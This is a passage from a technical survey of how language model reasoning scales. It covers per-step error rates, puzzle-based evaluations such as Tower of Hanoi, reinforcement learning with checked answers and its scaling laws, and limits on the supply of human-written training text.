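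In the final experiment, models received many words at once and had to return their sum. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not add more than six words. The table shows the longest lists that four models could add with at least 80 percent accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning. The last column gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each length.

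| Model | Steps | Equivalent step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could add a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, though their equivalent accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points. The last column is only a rough guide to these 2025 models' real error rates, because a reasoning model can notice and correct its mistakes. Addition is also an easy kind of long task, because a model can add parts of the list separately and combine the results, whereas in many problems each step depends on the one before.

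### How the error rate changes with size

Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted for more turns, but they did not fit a scaling law because each model family had at most four sizes. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to single steps, using models that take in and produce only images. The question appears as printed characters on a canvas, and the model redraws the canvas with one more step of working added. It then takes the new canvas as input and repeats the process until it has written an answer.

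The researchers trained models with 7.6 to 458 million parameters, using five random seeds at each size. They gave each model a correct canvas and counted how often the next one contained a wrong character. On a mixture of arithmetic expressions, long multiplication and factual questions, this error rate fell from 17.4 percent in the smallest model to 6.4 percent at 130 million parameters. They fitted a power law to the models with up to 130 million parameters, which gave an exponent of −0.360. The 458-million-parameter model's error rate was 3.7 percent, 2 percent below the power law's prediction in relative terms. On a task of tracing tangled curves, the exponent was −0.340 and the largest model's error rate was 8 percent above the prediction.

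This is good evidence that the reliability of a reasoning step can follow a power law, as loss does. However, the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the largest one used to fit the power law, and the tasks were narrow, with training problems generated by a program. The researchers left two other visual tasks out of the fit because models had already stopped improving on them at 33 million parameters.

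The exponent also determines how much longer a task a larger model can complete. If errors were independent, a model with an error rate of 17.4 percent per step could complete about 4 steps with a 50 percent chance of success, and one with an error rate of 3.7 percent could complete about 18. Increasing the parameters 60-fold would therefore let a model complete tasks about five times as long. At this rate, completing tasks ten times as long would take roughly 600 times the parameters.

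Accuracy on whole problems can still rise steeply as models grow. In a separate experiment with word problems, models that worked one step at a time solved 3.7 percent at 7.6 million parameters, 47.8 percent at 33 million and 78.6 percent at 130 million. Models that had to answer immediately stayed near 1 percent at every size. Chu and colleagues conclude that writing out steps helps only once a model can carry out each one reliably.

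### Longer problems and larger reasoning models

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, varied both model size and problem length. They tested five text reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) on more than 4,000 problems each. The models had to add a list of numbers, find the item at a given position in a list, decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, or check whether brackets are properly nested. The problems had 2 to 500 items.

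At each model size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items, n:

chance of success = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The floor is the success rate on extremely long problems, which can be above zero if guessing sometimes works. The decay scale, ν, measures how slowly success declines, so a larger ν means the model can handle longer problems. If the floor is 0 and the start is 1, the formula equals pⁿ, where p = e^(−1/ν).

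For addition, ν rose from 26 in the smallest model to 363 in the largest, which means the error rate per number fell from 3.7 to 0.3 percent. Across the five models, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by 1.61. Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, since each added parameter extends the manageable length by less than the one before.

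The other tasks were much less regular. The table shows results at the recommended setting for randomness in the models' answers. The formula has two versions, one with the same floor for all models and one whose floor varies with model size. For each task, the table uses the version that better predicted held-out results.

| Task | ν at 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion | Exponent (95% interval) |
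|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) |
| Item at a position | 75 | 202 | 615 | 287 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) |
| Odd or even | 25 | 81 | 57 | 42 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) |
| Brackets | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) |

The 32-billion-parameter model has a lower ν than the 14-billion-parameter model on two of the four tasks. For brackets, the results are compatible with no growth, although the exponent was 0.26 and 0.28 at the other two randomness settings. When Laber and colleagues assumed a shared floor for all sizes, the exponents for the odd-or-even and bracket tasks rose to 0.69, but the formula fitted much worse. Larger models that could not solve a long bracket problem still answered and were right about half the time by luck, while smaller ones often gave no answer. A shared floor can make this difference look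 like an ability to solve longer problems.

The sublinear power law is therefore well supported for addition but only loosely supported for the rest. The models' training may explain some of the irregularity. DeepSeek made all five by training existing models to imitate a much larger reasoning model. The 70-billion-parameter model started from Llama, while the others started from Qwen. Laber and colleagues also stopped each response at 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if the reasoning was unfinished, so this limit may have caused some of the failures on long problems.

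Larger models did not reach correct answers in fewer tokens. The length of correct answers grew as a power law in the number of items, but neither the exponent nor the overall level changed systematically with model size. On addition problems of medium length, for example, the fitted length was about 3,400 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, 11,700 for the next size up and 9,000 for the largest. Since compute per token grows with the number of parameters, a larger model in this family usually uses more compute for each correct answer, but it can solve longer problems. The researchers suggest that a solution may need a certain number of operations, or that training rewarded these models for correctness but not for brevity.

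### Apple's puzzles and the collapse in accuracy

Slow exponential decline is hard to reconcile with a widely discussed claim that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain difficulty. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder one notch at a time:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
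- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move, and one invalid move made the whole solution wrong. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond some level of difficulty both kinds scored close to zero. Near that level, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues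 concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Part of the collapse occurs because each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. Even if the error rate per move stays constant, the chance of a perfect solution drops suddenly. The table shows that chance for two made-up accuracies per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
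|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | 4% |

At the first accuracy, success collapses at about eight disks, roughly where the tested models failed. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 only moves the point of 50 percent success from six disks to twelve. Any model that sometimes makes mistakes will collapse at some number of disks, so a collapse on this puzzle doesn't show that the model has met a barrier.

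But a constant error rate doesn't explain every result. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. It also failed at about the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve, so step accuracy on one puzzle doesn't carry over to another. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data.

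#### Objections to the study

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested six or more pairs with a three-person boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a three-person boat can take at most five pairs. The objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles from a revised version of their paper. But the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable with the two-person boat the study used for that puzzle.

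Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for up to about 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that this limit can't directly explain failures at eight or nine disks, but attributes those to models stopping before they reached it. The reply quotes one that cut its list of moves short to avoid making the answer too long.

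That may have happened in some runs, and it could help explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. But it fits less well with where the first errors occurred. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that had just stopped would have left a correct but unfinished list. They dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of the paper. To test whether random choices caused the errors, they also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks.

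Lawsen asked models for a short computer program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. These models could therefore produce a method that works for any number of disks. They may not have reasoned it out, since the program is a standard textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data.

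The disagreement is partly about whether carrying out a known method counts as reasoning. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out), and argue that the models in the Apple study failed at execution. The models' ability to follow a correct plan for many moves before going wrong supports this view. Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models a solution method for two of the puzzles, and accuracy hardly changed. They see this as a sign of a deeper weakness, because following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. For Tower of Hanoi, the result does suggest that planning was not the main problem. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker, because the method supplied there was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to do much of the work of finding a solution.

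#### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking. It still describes Tower of Hanoi as a task where errors compound and accuracy collapses once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of.

GPT-5's result on sums gives an idea of how far the collapse could have moved. If the model moved disks as reliably as it adds numbers, it would solve ten disks about 90 percent of the time. But disk moves may well be harder, as the contrast between Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing suggests. The number of correct moves before the first error is a better measure for comparing generations of models than the number of disks, because a hundredfold gain in reliability adds only six or seven disks.

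### Systematic and random errors

The formula for task length treats errors as random slips, but a model can also make the same mistake every time it tries a problem. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question at least 30 times to measure how much of their error was systematic (bias) and how much was random (variance). If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, its error is systematic. If its answers vary between attempts, part of its error is random.

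The random share was larger on questions that took more reasoning. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the longer attempts also had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because hard questions need longer reasoning and also produce more scattered answers.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, total error on MMLU fell with size for both easy and hard questions. The random share of that error also fell on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues saw the random share rise more clearly in small Transformers that they trained to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their systematic error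 shrank much faster than their random error, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones if a model can try again. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the random part of the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic part stayed the same. An agent can't average several attempts this way if its actions can't be undone.

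## How reasoning training and longer thinking change what size buys

In November 2025, a model with 1.5 billion parameters narrowly beat DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. No curve of score against parameter count would have predicted this, because reasoning scores now also depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had on problems with checkable answers, and on how many tokens of reasoning it writes before it answers.

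*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small model, VibeThinker-1.5B, and compared it with other models. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Parameters | Long thinking | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.09 trillion | no | 69.6 | 49.5 | 75.1 |
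| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | no | 59.4 | 46.7 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | yes | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | yes | 81.4 | 72.9 | 68.4 |
| VibeThinker | 1.5 billion | yes | 80.3 | 74.4 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker's base model | 1.5 billion | no | 6.7 | 4.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | unpublished | no | 48.2 | 33.9 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | unpublished | yes | 76.0 | 69.2 | 79.6 |

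Long thinking doubled Claude Opus 4's score on the 2025 problems but did not improve its science score. On the same problems, Qwen3-32B with long thinking scored 23 points higher than Kimi K2 without it, though Kimi K2 has 34 times as many parameters. Kimi K2 scored higher on the science questions.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was a large step in pretraining without training for long thinking. OpenAI has not published its size, so the open models in the table are easier to compare. But even comparing those doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the large models without long thinking had also received reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, as Xu and colleagues note.

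### Learning from checked answers

Developers usually start with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then lets it learn from its own attempts. In a widely used version called GRPO, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, often 16, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
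3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive result and lowers it for the rest.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts.

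The number of tokens a model writes is a separate input that can change after training, so a small model that writes a long answer can use as much compute on a question as a much larger model that answers briefly. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes 40,000 tokens, the limit in VibeThinker's tests, uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A 60-billion-parameter model uses the same amount to write 1,000 tokens, ignoring the extra compute needed to attend to a long text.

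### VibeThinker's scores and gaps

VibeThinker started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. During supervised training, Xu and colleagues picked one checkpoint each for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, choosing those that solved the most problems in several attempts rather than those most accurate on the first. They then averaged the parameters of the four. Reinforcement learning gave most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. It began with mathematics, with a limit of 16,000 tokens that was later raised to 32,000, and then moved to code.

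This training cost about $7,800, compared with $294,000 for the equivalent stage of DeepSeek R1. Neither figure includes pretraining. VibeThinker's 4.4-point lead over R1 on the 2025 AIME is small, equal to little more than one problem out of 30. Its improvement over its base model, from 4.3 to 74.4, is much stronger evidence that training after pretraining matters.

Xu and colleagues argue that the base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because its developers released it in September 2024. The release date doesn't rule out memorisation from the training data Xu's team added later. They removed examples that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but a reworded problem could pass that filter.

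Factual knowledge remains VibeThinker's clearest weakness. It trails R1 by 25 points on GPQA, and Xu and colleagues suggest that small models may be inherently limited in general knowledge. This fits the finding that a model's capacity for facts grows with its parameters, since longer thinking can't supply a fact the model never stored. VibeThinker scored 30 points higher on GPQA than its base model, but some of that gain probably came from learning to give a valid answer, because the base model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

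### Below one billion parameters

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, trained models with 140, 360 and 950 million parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens. The final recipe trained the models to imitate millions of long worked solutions in mathematics, science and code, and used no reinforcement learning. The largest model scored 15.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 0.6 percent for OLMo-2 (1.48 billion parameters) and 0.3 percent for SmolLM2 (1.7 billion).

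Most of that advantage appears to come from the worked solutions. OLMo-2's standard instruction-following version scored 19.2 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the finished 950-million-parameter model scored 74.0. When the researchers trained both families on one pass through the same solutions, OLMo-2 scored 53.0 and the smaller model 57.8. The gap shrank from 55 points to 5, though the smaller model's remaining lead supports the researchers' case for their choice of pretraining text.

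Size still mattered within the family. The base models below had solved examples in their prompts, whereas the finished models had none.

| Parameters | MATH500, base | MATH500, finished | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.6% | 6.2% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| 360 million | 13.4% | 28.4% | 39.4% | 24.5% |
| 950 million | 26.8% | 74.0% | 61.6% | 67.5% |

The same training recipe raised MATH500 scores by 47 points at 950 million parameters but by fewer than 2 at 140 million. On GSM8K's school arithmetic, the two smaller models did worse after training. The change in prompts may explain some of that drop, and long solutions may also give a very small model more chances to make mistakes. Models below 400 million parameters produced no reliable AIME scores. Monad, which has 56 million parameters, wrote out steps but solved few arithmetic problems.

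The models also lost some knowledge when trained on mathematics and code. In a comparison of training mixtures, the 950-million-parameter model scored 45.6 percent on MMLU after training on science solutions alone and 40.4 percent after training on mathematics and code. Zhao and colleagues say this trade-off is worse in smaller models.

### Written steps at one million parameters

Models much smaller than these can benefit from written steps if the task doesn't require language. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained four-layer models with about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets. One task was to list the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. For ({[]}()), the answer is ({[, because the square brackets are inside the curly ones, which are inside the round ones.

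Some models learned to give the answer immediately. Others first wrote a series of shorter strings, leaving out brackets that couldn't be part of the answer. In the example, such a model would remove the shallow pair and write ({[]}) before answering. Valle and Reid call this protoreasoning.

Each model was trained on some nesting depths and tested on others. In a second task, the models had to find the largest group of neighbouring pairs with nothing inside them, and the size of the group varied instead of the depth. The table gives average accuracy over ten random seeds.

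| Values left out of training | Deepest pair, no steps | Deepest pair, with steps | Largest group, no steps | Largest group, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% | 85.8% | 97.1% |
| High | 50.9% | 66.7% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Low | 39.6% | 21.6% | 43.9% | 41.0% |

When the models wrote out steps, they were at least 97 percent accurate on unseen values between familiar ones. Accuracy improved most on unusually large groups, but only to 62 percent. Steps lowered accuracy on unusually shallow strings, probably because those need many more removals than the model had practised. When Valle and Reid replaced the steps with dots in training, accuracy on the middle depths fell to 4.3 percent, so the benefit came from what the model wrote and not from extra tokens to compute over.

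A program wrote the training steps, so these models did not discover the method. They also struggled with values beyond the training range, which suggests they hadn't learned a fully general procedure. But the experiment shows that a model doesn't need billions of parameters to use intermediate results it has written down.

### Does training create reasoning or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might make the model use its existing abilities more often. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. The researchers built fixed adjustments to the weights of a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using the strongest patterns already in each layer. They then used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, which set how strongly to apply those adjustments.

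After this reward-based training, the model answered 91 percent of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 83 percent after supervised training of 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model learn every detail of a worked solution, whereas a reward separates what helped from what didn't.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the paper gives the model's score before training as 76 percent in one place and 88.2 percent in another. The results are clearer on a wider set of six mathematics tests, where training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Reinforcement learning on all the parameters raised it to 55.2 percent, so training 13 produced about two thirds of the full gain.

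Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. A random birth year takes 5.9 bits to record, so 208 bits can hold about 35 of them, and the 13 numbers can't contain much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

This is strong evidence that training drew out existing ability in this model, but that ability may not have come from pretraining alone, because the model was an "Instruct" version that had already received further training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. On a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, training 196 parameters produced only 29 percent of the full gain.

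Giving a base model many attempts at a problem, before any reinforcement learning, can also reveal hidden ability. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt, but base models often caught up when allowed many. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on the first to 80 percent but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 2 to 40 percent. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

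Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern most often, especially in mathematics, when they allowed 1,024 attempts. But it did not hold on a puzzle called BoxNet, where training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics raised both its first-attempt accuracy, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of puzzles it solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34 to 51 percent.

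They also compared how the model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question used. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster binary search.

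A model may already have a strategy that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. If it uses the strategy 5 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that none of the 16 will show it. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a fixed number of attempts. A wider range therefore doesn't prove that training created a new strategy.

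Chess makes individual choices easier to track. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written-out lines of possible moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it also made correct moves that the model had almost never chosen more likely, along with some wrong moves.

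Qu argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them common. If it can do each step but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, provided it occasionally succeeds by chance. Qu cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had already learned two functions, f and g, learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. If the model can't do one of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

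Qu's own experiments on three small language models show how much those chance successes matter. Some models could carry out every step reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training, and models learn nothing from this method when every attempt fails. After a little supervised practice at combining steps, reinforcement learning led to large gains.

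Both readings are partly right, but most of the evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning draws out and recombines existing skills more than it creates new ones from nothing. This explains why pretraining still matters. In the chess experiments, the loss after pretraining predicted performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved faster. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

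### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1. That was only 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. As developers spend more on this stage, they need to know what it will return. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

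R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The example below uses made-up values of 30 percent for R₀, 61 percent for A, 4,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 2 for B.

| GPU-hours | Correct attempts |
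|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.8% |
| 2,000 | 36.2% |
| 4,000 | 45.5% |
| 8,000 | 54.8% |
| 16,000 | 59.2% |
| 32,000 | 60.5% |

Doubling the compute from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 9 points, but doubling it from 16,000 to 32,000 adds barely one. A power law for loss also has diminishing returns, but it doesn't level off this abruptly.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and closely predicted the result at 100,000. Forecasts for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, also worked. These extrapolations are much shorter than the 300-fold one for Delphi's pretraining loss. They also concern further training of the same model, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

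The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, computing the final layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Larger training batches also raised it. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, so a recipe that performs best early in training may not do so later.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a different law to compare models of different sizes. In their experiments on Qwen2.5 models, the share of wrong answers fell as a power of compute, with an exponent

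k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where N is the number of parameters and K_max and N₀ are fitted constants. Larger models learn faster, but the advantage levels off. Tripling the size from N₀ to 3N₀ raises k by half, and tripling it again raises k by only a fifth. A fit to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. At small compute budgets, however, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one because it could train for more steps.

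Under a power law, errors keep falling towards zero, while an S-curve levels off before then, so the two laws can't both hold indefinitely. Over a short range, though, they can look almost identical. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to nearly twice that compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

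Both forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Tan and colleagues similarly found steady gains on unfamiliar mathematics tests but very little improvement in code and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. These laws describe progress on the kind of problem a model is trained on, and that progress may not carry over to reasoning in general.

### Dividing compute between size and thinking

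Developers have to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the best division changes with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. For larger models, additional pretraining was often the better use of compute when the goal was to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

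A larger model can reach a level of performance that a smaller one may not reach even with longer training. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model (Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token) overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. Raising the token limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so someone running a short experiment could wrongly conclude that longer thinking isn't worthwhile.

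None of these laws gives the number of extra thinking tokens a model would need when answering a question to make up for having fewer parameters. That number probably differs between tasks, since an estimate from addition problems may be useless for a science question that depends on a fact the model doesn't know.

Memory can also limit how far longer thinking makes up for smaller size, because a model stores information about every token it has written. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory. The 950-million-parameter model ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens and the 360-million-parameter model at 32,000. Only the 140-million-parameter model could write 32,000 tokens, and it solves about 6 percent of the problems in MATH500.

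## Limits expected at large scale

The largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin forecast to within 0.2 percent, took 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. Developers could run short of text or money well before loss reaches its irreducible floor. Some skills could also get worse as models grow, and tests could stop registering improvement.

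### The supply of human text

When developers split compute between model size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the amount of text grows as the square root of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the amount of text needed more than doubles every year. The supply of human-written text grows more slowly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl, the web archive behind most training collections, as holding over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. It gains 3 to 5 billion pages a month, or at most 20 percent a year.

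In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and repeated training on the same text. If trends continued, they expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained models on much more text than the compute-optimal amount.

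A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 54 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that level in early 2028. The low and high ends of the interval give dates of summer 2026 and summer 2029. These dates assume that Grok 4's compute went into pretraining, and they would be later if much of it went into reinforcement learning.

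*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic. It assumes that the next generation of models will need a hundred times more compute and ten times more text than today's models, and that the available human text would cover only about a tenth of the text needed. This implies that today's models have already used nearly all of it. By Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, however, there is still about seven times as much text as a compute-optimal run of Grok 4's size would need.

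Once models have used all the available text, more text may not lower the loss much. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the data term falls from 0.066 at 2 trillion tokens to 0.011 at 300 trillion, so unlimited further text would lower the loss by only 0.011. This estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. The average loss can also barely change while rare skills such as two-hop inference change a lot, so a shortage of text might affect reasoning more than it affects the loss.

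### What repeated text costs

Developers who run short can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured in 2023 what this costs. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their results, about four passes are almost as good as new text, worthwhile gains continue until about 16, and they end at 40. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains the formula behind this, which converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

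D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The table uses an R* of 15, close to the value Muennighoff and colleagues fitted.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| no limit | 16 × U |

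Newer experiments show that repeating data too many times can do harm, whereas in this formula another pass can only become worthless. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that with too many repeats the loss started to rise, both in pretraining and in later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measures the damage by comparing the actual loss with the loss the Chinchilla formula would predict if every repeated token were new. Across three model sizes and three amounts of text, the gap grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, R. The paper proposes adding a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows as R raised to a power greater than 1. If that power were 1.5, going from 4 repeats to 16 would multiply the damage by eight. Repeated tokens still shrink the data term, so the loss first falls and then rises as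 the penalty overtakes the gain.

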